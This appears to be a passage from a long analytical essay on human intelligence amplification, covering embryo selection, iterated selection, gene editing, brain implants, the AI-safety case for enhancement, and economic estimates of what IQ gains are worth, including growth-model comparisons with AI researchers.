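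Answering a survey is much easier than going through IVF, which involves hormone injections, surgery to collect the eggs and a high chance of failure. Branwen doubts that more than about 10 per cent of Americans would use a method that requires IVF. If one baby in ten came from a selected embryo from 2027 onwards, and each gained 6 IQ points, which is a generous estimate, the average for each year's births would be 0.6 points higher than without selection. By 2067 fewer than half of working-age people would have been born since selection began, so the average among workers would be about a quarter of a point higher.

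The effect on exceptional ability would be larger. If a whole generation gained 6 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise about three and a half times, from 1.3 to 4.7 per thousand. If one child in ten were selected, the share would rise by about a quarter. The effect on an economy would depend on how much of its progress comes from a few unusually able people. There are also other ways to gain a few points. Gusev notes that several studies have found that education, which does not require IVF, raises IQ.

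### Iterated selection and strong amplification

Doctors can't safely collect hundreds of eggs from one woman, but biologists may eventually be able to make them from her skin cells. Branwen expects that choosing among hundreds of embryos could in practice add 15 to 30 IQ points, or one to two standard deviations. The child would still be fully related to both parents.

Iterated embryo selection would go further by fitting several generations of selection into a few years. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's description of the steps:

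1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large.

No child is born between rounds, so a dozen rounds might take six years instead of three centuries. But the cells would need to come from many donors to avoid inbreeding, which would make the child less closely related to the parents who raise it. Branwen guesses that a full programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million. That cost could be spread over many children, though few parents might want a child so distantly related to them.

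This is the main route to strong amplification, which its advocates define as producing people about seven standard deviations above the present average, or an IQ of 205. That is far beyond what any test can measure. About one person in a trillion would reach it by chance, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived.

Advocates argue that scientists already know enough about which genomes to aim for. A score that explains one-ninth of the variance in IQ has a correlation of one-third with it. If a laboratory could produce a genome ten standard deviations above average on that score, the child's expected IQ would be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average. An expected gain of seven standard deviations in IQ would require a genome 21 standard deviations above average on the score, or about 16 if the correlation were 0.45, as the screening company's researchers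 believe.

This calculation extrapolates linearly far beyond the data. Researchers estimate the effects of variants from ordinary people, almost all of whom score within four standard deviations of the average. The twin study found no sign of nonlinearity within that range, but it had no data at ten or twenty standard deviations. Variants that each help a little in an ordinary brain might interfere with each other when thousands of them occur together.

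A more immediate obstacle is that cells grown in a laboratory generally lack the epigenetic state an embryo needs to develop normally. This state is the pattern of chemical marks on and around DNA that controls which genes are active. Scientists don't fully understand what the right pattern is or how to produce it, and advocates regard this as the main bottleneck. Some hope to avoid it by assembling the genome from chromosomes taken from natural sperm and eggs, which already have the right marks.

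Gene editing would avoid repeated rounds of selection by changing the variants directly. However, each edit adds very little, so a large gain requires hundreds of them, and every edit risks damaging DNA elsewhere. Editing also requires knowing which variant causes an effect, while selection can use a variant that tends to be inherited along with the cause. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the twenty-year wait, but advocates put the optimistic limit at two or three standard deviations. Many cells would remain unedited, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood.

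Cloning an exceptionally able person would not require a polygenic score. Branwen estimates that it could produce gains of three to four standard deviations, but many countries ban it and he expects hardly anyone to use it.

### Algernon's law

If higher intelligence were useful and easy to produce, evolution should already have produced it. Advocates of enhancement call this constraint Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose enhanced intelligence soon fades. More precisely, any change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't would probably, on balance, have reduced the number of surviving descendants. A simple change that raises intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback.

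The law has several loopholes. Some drawbacks no longer matter much. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce but is a trivial one now. Natural selection also favors traits that increase reproduction, whereas many people would accept having fewer children in return for a better mind. Finally, selection is too weak to remove slightly harmful mutations as fast as they appear, which is why Miller expected large gains from editing them out.

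These loopholes apply better to embryo selection and gene editing than to drugs. Selection and editing combine variants that already exist in healthy people, whereas a drug usually pushes one chemical system away from its evolved level, so most advocates of strong amplification expect little from drugs. A genome with thousands of favourable variants could still have hidden drawbacks, because natural selection has never acted on one.

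### Brain implants

Neuralink placed its first brain implant, which had 1,024 electrodes, in a paralysed man in January 2024. The company reported that he could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Coupé and colleagues. The implant greatly helped a man who could not use his hands, but a healthy person can already convey information several times faster by talking.

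More electrodes would raise the rate. Advocates of strong amplification think a major gain in problem-solving would require more than a million connections, while existing implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, so surgeons can't simply insert a thousand times as many.

Another reason they rate brain–computer interfaces low is that nobody knows what the computer should do with the brain's signals, a problem better electrodes would not solve. Engineers can program the computer to move a cursor, but they don't know how to write code that improves a half-formed thought. A fast connection to a search engine would save the user some typing and reading but would not improve their thinking.

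They see more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons can already use one another's signals. An implant could link distant areas of one brain through wires, which carry signals faster than nerve fibres, or it could link the brains of two people. Linking two people might need only about a hundredth as many connections. Nobody knows whether two linked people would solve harder problems than two people talking. Some researchers think this view underestimates ordinary interfaces, because surgeons have so far been very cautious and have concentrated on areas that handle movement and the senses.

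### The safety argument for strong amplification

Advocates of strong amplification want it mainly because of AI. They believe that machines much more capable than people will destroy most of what humans value unless somebody works out how to build them safely. They think this requires solving philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available, so they want to create many people who could. Screening that adds 6 points would do little to achieve this, as would removing lead from water pipes, which they also support.

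The argument depends on the assumption that a shortage of intelligence holds AI safety back. The constraint might instead be a shortage of time, of people working on the right problems, or of good judgement, which doesn't reliably improve with IQ among people who are already very clever. Many able people in the field disagree about basic questions, perhaps because progress requires a genius, but perhaps just because the field is young.

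The most common objection is that children take too long to grow up. Some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human researchers within the next year or two, but even if scientists solved the epigenetic step tomorrow, the first enhanced adults wouldn't start work until the late 2040s. One researcher who spent years on enhancement before moving to AI safety thinks there is nowhere near enough time for even a single generation. Advocates answer that AI will probably take longer than these forecasters expect. They add that delaying AI helps only if somebody uses the extra time to find a solution, and they propose using it to create more capable people.

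Enhanced people might also build dangerous AI sooner, as Bostrom's argument implies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, first described iterated embryo selection in 2009. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) calls the technique possibly the only form of amplification, apart from whole brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first, but leaves open whether it would improve or worsen them. Greater wisdom might help. However, work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe, so a sudden supply of brilliant researchers could speed up capability work more than safety work.

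It would be hard to prevent this by reserving enhancement for safety researchers, because every parent and government would value the methods, and a child selected for ability may grow up to prefer a job at an AI company. An international halt to advanced AI would deal with both replies while it lasted. But it would have to last at least twenty years after the enhancement methods worked, and the enhanced generation would then have to agree to keep it in place until they had finished their work.

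## How much output rises when people are more capable

The economic value of a few extra IQ points depends on how much more a slightly more capable person produces. Almost nobody has studied this to evaluate intelligence amplification, so the useful evidence comes from economists studying why some people earn more than others, what protecting children from lead is worth, and why some countries grow faster.

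Economists measure two returns to ability. The private return is what a more capable person gains, mostly in pay. The social return is what everybody gains. It can be larger than the private return, as when an engineer's idea saves money for a hundred other firms and she collects only a little of the value she creates. It can also be smaller, as when a graduate beats an equally useful rival to a well-paid job and gains a salary while adding almost nothing to the economy.

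### Test scores and pay

The simplest method is to compare people's test scores in youth with their later pay, adjusting for other differences between them. Lin, Lutter and Ruhm (2016), in *Cognitive Performance and Labor Market Outcomes*, did this for a representative sample of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Almost all of the initial 6,111 people took a military aptitude test in vocabulary, reading and mathematics between the ages of 16 and 23. Interviewers then followed them until they were about 50.

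When scores are converted to the IQ scale, one extra point went with about 1.1 per cent more income at age 28, 1.6 per cent at 38 and 1.7 per cent at 48. The gain may grow with age because employers take years to discover how able somebody is, and because early skills make later ones easier to learn. Over a whole working life, the gain was 1.43 per cent per point. Lin and colleagues valued one point at $13,030 for a child born in 2014, discounting future earnings by 3 per cent a year. At 7 per cent, the value falls to about $2,600, because the child won't start earning for two decades.

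Between a quarter and a third of the extra income came from working longer hours, so the gain in hourly pay was about 1 per cent per point, the round figure economists often use.

The main weakness of these estimates is that able people also tend to have other advantages. Adjusting for family background, self-esteem and similar traits reduced the estimates by about a third. Lin and colleagues had only crude measures of personality, so better ones might reduce the estimates further. Test scores at 16 to 23 also partly reflect schooling, so they measure developed skill as well as native ability.

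Surveys of adults in other countries give similar figures. *Returns to Skills Around the World* reports that wages rise by 18 per cent for each standard deviation in numeracy, or about 1.2 per cent per IQ point if a standard deviation of numeracy is equivalent to 15 points. The figure is 28 per cent in the United States but 12 to 15 per cent in the Nordic countries. It tends to be lower where unions are strong, employment protection is strict and the public sector is large. Extra numeracy probably does not raise a worker's output twice as much in the United States as in Denmark, so some of the difference must reflect how countries set pay.

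A newer survey, from 2023, covers adults in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills*, numeracy one standard deviation higher goes with wages 9 per cent higher among people with the same years of schooling. That is about 0.6 per cent per IQ point. This probably understates the whole benefit, since ability also raises pay by helping people stay in education.

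Advocates of enhancement have used higher figures. *Smart Policy*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, cites a study in which each IQ point added 2.1 per cent to men's income and 3.6 per cent to women's. The lifetime estimates by Lin and colleagues are about half as large, at 1.1 per cent for men and 1.7 per cent for women.

American regulators put a dollar value on IQ points because they have to decide how much to spend on removing lead. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency valued a point at $8,760 to $12,512 in lifetime income. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports that the agency expects a rule on lead in household dust to bring $831 million to $3.1 billion a year in benefits by preventing IQ loss. Neltner (2026) puts the corresponding benefits of a rule on lead in drinking water at $6.8 billion to $11 billion a year.

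The same prices apply to embryo selection. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the average buyer lost $358 under Branwen's lowest value for an IQ point and gained $6,230 under his highest. Faster, Please!'s *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* says some parents now spend up to $50,000 on genetic tests that might add three or four points. At $13,030 a point, that gain would be worth $39,000 to $52,000, so parents who spend $50,000 pay roughly its full value even if every embryo they choose becomes a baby.

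### What happens when childhood conditions change

Natural experiments offer better evidence of cause and effect, because an outside event raises or lowers the ability of some children but not of otherwise similar ones. Sweden, for example, removed lead from petrol between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, which reduced children's exposure much more in some places than in others. *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson, 2009) compared children from nine birth years and found that lower exposure improved school results, cognitive ability and success at work.

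*Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2020) followed 800,000 of these children into adulthood and found that lower exposure raised earnings by up to 4 per cent. If each IQ point raises earnings by 1 per cent, a gain of four points would account for all of this. But lead also affects behaviour, and changes in traits other than intelligence explained a sizeable part of its effect on education and crime. A working-paper version, *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (2017), identifies conscientiousness, neuroticism and disruptive behaviour as the important traits. Embryo selection for IQ might not improve any of them.

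The benefits of removing lead also became much smaller once exposure fell below certain levels. The effects of protecting a brain from damage may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of improving a healthy one.

Poor countries have more damage to prevent. *National IQ and National Productivity* (Jones, 2011) collects studies from Asia. One found a 13-point IQ gap between children in two Indian villages, one of which had too much fluoride in its water. Another found a 10-point gap between areas of a Chinese province with high and normal exposure to arsenic. The paper also cites a review that treats shortages of iodine and iron as especially serious risks to children's mental development. The villages may have differed in other ways, but a trial in the Indian city of Pune tested a supplement directly. After ten weeks of extra zinc, children got 15 to 25 per cent more answers right on a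 pattern-finding test. They were tested right after the treatment, so the trial can't show whether they earned more as adults.

Schooling raises both IQ and pay. Jones cites research on wars and racial segregation, which kept some children out of school for reasons unrelated to their ability. Each extra year of school raised IQ by 1 to 4 points. A year of schooling typically raises income by about 10 per cent, according to *Higher Test Scores or More Schooling?* (Breton, 2013). If each IQ point raises income by 1 per cent, higher IQ accounts for between a tenth and two-fifths of that increase. The rest must come from things like specific knowledge, work habits and the value of a diploma. The share due to intelligence is lower if some of the IQ gains are "hollow", meaning that pupils get better at the test without getting better at solving other problems.

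More capable people also need opportunities to use their ability. Bhalotra, Karlsson and colleagues, in *Infant Health, Cognitive Performance, and Earnings*, studied a Swedish health programme for infants that raised the primary-school test scores of both boys and girls. Only the girls later gained in secondary schooling, employment and earnings. More girls than before reached the top fifth of scores, but they also benefited from new opportunities, so the same improvement in ability might have done little for girls a generation earlier.

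Conception is the closest natural experiment to embryo selection, because chance determines which half of each parent's genes a child inherits. Faster, Please! describes a study by Sjoerd van Alten and colleagues that linked Dutch genetic data to tax records. When a parent's genetic score for education was 10 per cent higher, the child stayed in school about a month longer. About half of the effect of parents' genes came through inheritance, and the rest through the home the parents provided. A selected embryo would get only the inherited part, though its own children might benefit from both.

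### Test scores and national growth

Studies of individual pay miss any benefits that go to other people. Comparisons of whole countries can include them, but countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of ability.

Hanushek and Woessmann (2020), in *Education, knowledge capital, and economic growth*, combined the results of international mathematics and science tests into one score for each of 50 countries. Among countries with the same income and years of schooling in 1960, a country that scored one standard deviation higher grew 2 percentage points a year faster until 2000. Over forty years, that would make it more than twice as rich as the other country. Initial income and years of schooling explained 25 per cent of the differences in growth, and adding test scores raised this to 73 per cent. Once test scores were included, years of schooling had almost no effect,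 so what pupils learn seems to matter more for growth than how long they spend in school.

Fast growth might have caused the high scores instead. To check, Hanushek and Woessmann compared test scores from before 1985 with growth from 1985 onwards. The effect was nearly twice as large, though they had suitable data for only 25 countries. They also found that countries whose scores improved tended to grow faster than before, but only 12 countries had tested pupils often enough to be included.

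They also looked at immigrants to the United States, who all work in the same economy. Immigrants from high-scoring countries earned more if they had gone to school there, but not if they had gone to school in America. This is good evidence that better schools make people more productive. It is weaker evidence that biological enhancement would, because an advantage in inborn ability should have helped both groups.

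Heller-Sahlgren and Jordahl (2023), in *Test scores and economic growth*, extended the analysis to 2016 and got a smaller effect of 1.3 percentage points a year. They state that their estimates do not prove causation.

Critics object mainly to the timing, because a 15-year-old who takes a test in 2000 can't have contributed to growth in 1970. *America's Economic Future Does Not Hinge on PISA Scores* (Komatsu and Rappleye, 2017) used the same countries and methods but compared test scores from 1964 to 2003 with growth from 1995 to 2014. The share of the variation in growth that test scores explained fell from 57 to 11 per cent. In a later article for NORRAG, an education policy network, Komatsu and Rappleye used a survey of working-age adults, which avoids the need for a time lag, and found virtually no relationship between adults' skills and growth.

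Breton adds that most of the scores date from 1990 or later, so they describe the workforce of about 2020, whereas many workers in 1960 had never been to school. In a study of growth in 49 countries between 1985 and 2005, he found that higher test scores raised growth only where adults had averaged less than 7.5 years of schooling in 1985. In better-educated countries, spending more on schooling raised growth instead.

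With so few countries, a handful of fast growers can change the result, so no method is likely to settle this. Using early scores answers the objection about timing, but only for half of the original sample. Breton's result is especially important for IA because he found no benefit from higher scores in rich, well-educated countries, where embryo selection would probably start. The 2-percentage-point figure is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate than as a central one.

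### Garett Jones's "hive mind"

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a nation gains far more from a higher average IQ than a person gains from a higher individual one. Within a country, people who score 15 points higher earn about 15 per cent more, while countries whose average is 15 points higher produce 150 per cent more per worker. Jones later expanded the argument into a book, *Hive Mind*.

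Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, measured how much of a national advantage people take with them when they emigrate. They found that immigrants to the United States earned 1 per cent more for each extra point in their home country's average IQ, with or without an adjustment for education. They calculated that differences in workers' own productivity due to IQ could explain about a sixth of global inequality in income, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude in the abstract that cognitive skills matter more for groups than for individuals. But immigrants are rarely typical of the countries they leave. They also leave behind courts, roads and governments, any of which could explain why one country is richer than another.

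Jones proposes four ways in which other people's intelligence could make a person richer.

One is saving. A review of about two dozen studies found that people with higher IQs were almost always more patient. Patient people save more, and their savings pay for machines and buildings that make everyone's work more productive. Countries with higher average IQs have more capital relative to output, with a correlation of 0.64.

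Another is cooperation. Jones collected dozens of American university experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more for every additional 100 points in their university's average admission test score. In later experiments, he and his colleagues found that the pair's IQ was five times as important as either player's IQ. If this is true outside the laboratory, a more intelligent country could spend less on enforcing contracts and resolving political conflicts.

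The argument from teamwork uses Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In some production, one mistake ruins the product. Suppose ten workers each perform one step correctly 95 per cent of the time. The share of sound products is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Replacing one worker with somebody who is right 99 per cent of the time raises output by only 4 per cent, but replacing all ten raises it by 51 per cent. An employer who compares individual workers would see only the small effect.

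This theory needs to explain why less skilled people in rich countries still earn fairly good wages. In a model described by Econlib, they work in jobs where mistakes do less harm, while the productivity of the best workers in industries where mistakes are more damaging determines the general level of pay.

The fourth channel is voting. Americans who do well on a vocabulary test are more likely to share economists' views about markets and trade, so a more intelligent electorate might choose policies that make the country richer. This is probably the weakest of the four arguments, because the evidence comes from one country and is relevant only if economists are right and governments follow voters.

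Jones does not calculate how much each channel contributes. The evidence usually covers only one step, such as the link between IQ and patience, rather than the whole path from IQ to national output. In an earlier growth model by Jones, the benefit of moving from the bottom tenth of countries by IQ to the top tenth was between 75 and 350 per cent. That range is too wide to be much use for predicting the effect of a small increase in IQ.

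### Reverse causation and poor data

Prosperity could raise IQ, since rich countries can afford better food, medicine and schools. Jones replies that East Asian countries had average scores above 100 when many of them were poor, and that their scores changed little as they became rich. Collins, in *Jones on IQ and productivity*, thinks Jones handles this and many of the other standard objections well.

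That seems too generous. East Asia shows that a poor country can have high scores, but not that poverty has no effect on scores elsewhere. Jones's examples of lead, arsenic and malnutrition suggest that poverty does lower them. If poverty lowers IQ and low IQ also keeps countries poor, the 6 per cent figure includes both effects and overstates the benefit of raising IQ alone.

History provides another check. Average IQ scores in developed countries have risen by 2 to 3 points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. If each point raised output by 6 per cent, this would have added 1.2 to 1.8 per cent a year, which is most of the growth that rich countries have had in recent decades and would leave little for new technology or other investment to explain. Either most of the rise in scores did not reflect a real gain in intelligence, as James Flynn argued, or a point raises output by much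 less than 6 per cent. At 1 per cent per point, the contribution would be a more plausible 0.2 to 0.3 per cent a year.

The national averages are also unreliable. The psychologist Richard Lynn and two co-authors compiled most of them from published studies. Some of those studies used large, carefully chosen samples, but others used whichever classrooms were available. A test designed in one country can also be inaccurate in another. Researchers in Bangladesh replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute", but still did not trust the results enough to report them as IQ points.

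Jones answers that the averages agree fairly well with international tests in mathematics and science. Those tests have sampling problems too. Breton notes that fewer than half of India's teenagers were in secondary school when the tests were given, so its scores overstate the ability of the whole age group. Random errors would usually make the link between IQ and income look weaker than it is, but errors that are larger in poor countries could make it look stronger.

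Jones prefers to raise a country's average by admitting more highly skilled immigrants. They can start work at once, so for a government that accepted his hive mind argument, immigration would be much faster than embryo selection. But immigration mainly moves ability from one country to another, whereas enhancement would add to the world's total.

### The most able people

Even modest enhancement would make exceptionally able people more common, so their contribution to output matters. Heller-Sahlgren and Jordahl compared how economic growth varied with the share of pupils who scored at least 600 on international tests and with the share who reached a basic level of 400. Growth was 0.87 percentage points a year faster in countries with 10 percentage points more top performers, but only 0.18 points faster in those with 10 points more pupils at the basic level.

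In an earlier paper, Hanushek and Woessmann also found that top performers had a larger effect in poorer countries. They report that the two groups make each other more valuable, as they would if inventors needed skilled workers to put their ideas into practice. Heller-Sahlgren and Jordahl looked for the same pattern and found little sign of it.

A score of 600 is only one standard deviation above the average for rich countries, and about one pupil in six in a typical rich country scores at least that high. These studies therefore provide evidence about good engineers and managers, but almost none about geniuses.

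Pay is a poor guide to the value of genius, since a mathematician whose theorem makes billions for other people may earn less than an accountant. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study in which average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then stopped rising. People with higher salaries were on average less than one standard deviation above the mean in ability. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors and judges were unrelated to ability. Ability may stop mattering above a certain level, or luck, family and ambition may determine who gets the highest salaries.

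Research on inventors suggests that countries already waste much of their talent. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Differences in early test scores explained relatively little of this gap. Bell and colleagues estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poor families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. Similarly, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé found that teenagers from poor countries who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad later produced less mathematics than equally high-scoring competitors from rich countries.

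By comparison, embryo selection for one child in ten would increase the number of people with exceptionally high IQs by only about a quarter. Better opportunities for able children might increase invention much more, without raising anybody's intelligence. The two policies could work together, since enhanced children need opportunities too.

### The economic case for enhancement

Sandberg and Savulescu (2011) are among the few writers to address enhancement directly. In *The Social and Economic Impacts of Cognitive Enhancements*, they consider drugs, genetic changes, magnetic brain stimulation and neural implants. They respond mainly to the fear that such technologies would divide society, and argue that enhancement could bring significant social and economic benefits. IEET adds that even a small gain in general ability can be valuable because people use it for so many things, whereas external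 tools tend to give large gains in narrow tasks.

Equal access to a technology does not guarantee equal benefits from it. The usual proposal for keeping enhancement from dividing society is to make it cheap and available to everyone. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* tests this proposal against the history of information technology, which made workers much more productive but affected some groups differently from others.

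The gap between 1 and 6 per cent per point is crucial to this dispute because it affects who benefits from enhancement. If the only benefit is the 1 per cent that enhanced people earn for themselves, they keep nearly all of it, and people who compete with them for jobs may lose. If Jones is right about the 6 per cent, about five-sixths of the benefit goes to the country as a whole, so unenhanced people have good reason to want others to be enhanced.

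### Five extra points for one birth in ten

If one baby in ten gains 5 IQ points from now on, and each point raises earnings by 1 per cent, those babies will earn 5 per cent more as adults, so the total earnings of people born in each year will be 0.5 per cent higher.

For the first twenty years, total output doesn't change at all, because the children are still growing up. After 45 years, people born in 25 different years since enhancement began are working, out of about 45 birth years in the workforce. Total earnings are therefore higher by

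0.5% × 25/45 ≈ 0.28%.

If investment keeps pace with the rise in workers' productivity, output rises by the same proportion. That increase equals about seven weeks of normal growth in an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year.

The same calculation with other estimates of the value of a point gives:

| Gain per IQ point | Source of the estimate | Extra output after 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | OECD, people with equal schooling | 0.17% |
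| 1% | Jones and Schneider, immigrants | 0.28% |
| 1.4% | Lin and colleagues, lifetime income | 0.40% |
| 6% | Jones, differences between countries | 1.7% |

Even the highest figure amounts to only about ten months of normal growth, spread over 45 years. It also depends on the assumption that a country which raises its average IQ by a quarter of a point becomes slightly more like a richer country, with better institutions and more saving. None of the comparisons between countries tested the effect of such a rise.

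In Hanushek and Woessmann's analysis, higher test scores instead raise the growth rate. If 15 IQ points equal one standard deviation on their tests, output after 45 years would be about 0.5 per cent higher. Annual growth would by then be about 0.04 percentage points higher, and would keep rising until the whole workforce had been born since enhancement began. After a century, output would be nearly 4 per cent higher. The long-run effect therefore depends heavily on whether greater ability raises output once or makes it grow faster permanently.

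Output would also rise more with wider use and larger gains. If output rises by 1 per cent per point, every baby would have to gain about 18 points to raise it by 10 per cent within 45 years. If it rises by 6 per cent per point, a gain of 3 points for every baby would be enough, or 30 points for one baby in ten.

None of these estimates can be extrapolated to strong amplification. At 1 per cent per point, someone seven standard deviations above the average would earn less than three times the average wage, and many surgeons and executives already earn that much. Someone that far beyond the present human range would presumably be worth more to an economy, but most of that value would come from discoveries that other people use, and wages barely measure it.

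## What growth models predict for each route

The estimates for enhancement differed most over whether greater ability raises output once or permanently speeds up its growth. Growth models, the equations economists use to explain why economies get richer, can separate these two effects. Economists designed hardly any of them to study amplified humans, but most include workers or researchers. A modeler can make those people more capable, or replace them with AI, and compare the results.

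### Hanson's condition for fast growth

In the 1990s computing power was doubling about every two years, while consumption per person took about 35. Hanson, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), asked what would make the whole economy grow as fast as computers. He started from the return that savers demand:

*r* = *p* + *a* × *g*.

Here *r* is the real rate of return, *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. *a* measures how averse people are to risk, which also determines how much less they value an extra dollar once they are richer. Hanson set *p* at 3 per cent a year and *a* at 1, so growth of 2 per cent goes with a return of 5 per cent. Growth raises the return because people who expect to be richer later would rather spend now, so borrowers have to pay them more to wait.

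He then added investment. Suppose that people devote a share *s* of the world's capital to making more capital, that investors keep a share *i* of the benefits they create, and that population grows at a rate *n*. The worst project that anyone undertakes must then bring a total return of

*A* = (*p* − *a* × *n*) / (*i* − *a* × *s*).

Hanson guessed that *i* was 50 per cent, and population was growing by 1.4 per cent a year. His estimate of *s* for 1995 was 34 per cent. The other rows show what the same equations require for faster growth:

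| Share of capital making more capital | Total return on the worst project | Investor's return | Growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

The economy therefore has two modes. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to invest more, and returns barely move. Hanson estimated that between 1750 and 1995 the share of capital invested rose fivefold while returns rose only from 3 to 5 per cent. In the fast mode, *s* is close to *i*, so people have little room to invest more, and better technology directly raises returns and speeds up growth. He extended the trend and expected the world to reach the fast mode around 2150.

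A new technology could get there sooner only by greatly raising the return on the worst investment anyone makes. Raising the best returns is not enough, because rivals race to be first. If a project will be hugely profitable in ten years, somebody will start it as soon as it is barely profitable, and the race will use up the extra profit. The technology must therefore improve almost every kind of investment, and most investments need many inputs. Hanson pointed out that free electricity generation would change little at first, because most of what customers pay for is delivery. Similarly, computers were getting cheaper much faster than anyone could train people who understood both computers and the business that needed them.

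Greater intelligence is a good candidate for such a technology, since people use it in nearly every investment and it would ease the shortage of trained people. Embryo selection is broad enough but far too weak. Autonomous AI could be both broad and strong, and Hanson later modelled it. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), his 2001 model begins with expensive machines that do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. They end up doing most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to around 40 per cent, roughly the pace at which computing capacity improved. Such machines meet his 1998 condition because they let factories produce labour, the most widely used input.

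Trammell and Korinek observe in their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) that if a machine able to do all human work can be built at some cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building, even if that cost never falls.

### Interest rates as a forecast

James Miller used similar reasoning about enhanced children in Business Insider India's *Genetically enhancing our children could raise interest rates* (2016). He imagined that in 2021 clinics produced babies who would grow up to have IQs 15 points higher, and that experts expected a further 50-point gain within ten years. The children would not work for two decades, but he thought real interest rates would rise at once because governments would borrow against a richer tax base, firms would buy equipment and land for a more capable workforce, and households would save less for retirement.

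Hanson's first equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each IQ point raises output by 1 per cent, a workforce that gained 65 points would produce about 90 per cent more. Spread over the 45 years it takes to replace a workforce, that would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth and, with *a* equal to 1, the same amount to interest rates. The extra growth would begin only when the children started work, so the rate on a ten-year loan would hardly change, while that on a thirty-year loan would rise by about half a point. Miller's firms would also have reason to wait, because equipment that loses 5 per cent of its value a year would be worth about a third of its price by the time the children could use it. His argument is stronger for land and government debt.

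The enhancement that companies sell now would have too small an effect to notice. If one birth in ten gained five points, annual growth would rise by only about a hundredth of a percentage point over the same 45 years.

Economists can also use the equation to infer expected growth from interest rates, and so test whether investors expect transformative AI. Suppose investors expect growth of 2 per cent a year for ten years and 30 per cent a year for the next twenty. Average growth over the thirty years is then about 21 per cent a year, and a thirty-year loan should pay about 24 per cent a year after inflation. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from the borrowers' side. In an economy where machines can build machines without people, the interest rate has to equal the return on those machines, because nobody would lend for less.

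Low long-term rates would therefore be evidence that investors do not expect such a boom, though investors can be wrong. High rates would be harder to interpret, because people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save, so fear of catastrophe could raise rates as much as hope of a boom. The equation also assumes that savers share in the growth, but people who expect machines to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down.

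### Better researchers and more researchers

Over the long run, growth in rich countries depends on new technology, so the most important difference between the routes lies in what they do to research. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for the number of researchers. With average ability added, it becomes

growth of technology = *c* × (*q* × *N*)^λ / *A*^β,

where *q* is the researchers' average ability, *N* is their number, *A* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate, which means that

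long-run growth = (λ/β) × growth of (*q* × *N*).

Trammell and Korinek use a value of about one third for λ/β, based on research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, total research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year to keep technology growing by 1 per cent a year.

If enhancement doubles researchers' ability once, technology eventually ends up 26 per cent higher than it would have been (2^(1/3) = 1.26) and then grows at its old rate. The gain takes decades to arrive. If λ is 1 and technology was growing by 1 per cent a year, growth jumps to 2 per cent on the day ability doubles. After 23 years, technology is about 14 per cent higher than it would have been, and growth has fallen back to 1.3 per cent because researchers have used up the easier ideas sooner.

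If AI researchers instead fully replace human ones and their number grows by 40 per cent a year, long-run growth rises towards a third of that rate, or about 13 per cent a year. It stays there for as long as the number of AI researchers keeps growing by 40 per cent a year.

The AI researchers raise growth permanently because their number keeps rising, while the enhanced researchers improve only once. Enhancement that continued would also raise growth permanently. If better tools made researchers 3 per cent more productive every year, growth would be one percentage point higher. Productivity gains that fast would be hard to achieve through biological enhancement. If research productivity rose by about 1 per cent per IQ point, as pay does, doubling it would take 70 points, and a gain of 3 per cent a year would mean adding about 75 points every 25 years.

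Engelbart's bootstrapping fits the same equation. If researchers' ability rises in proportion to the technology they use, each gain in technology brings a further gain a third as large. In Yudkowsky's compiler example, this means *k* is one third, so the growth rate rises by half and then settles. Trammell and Korinek get the same result for machines that can replace people in research but not in production, with long-run growth rising from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

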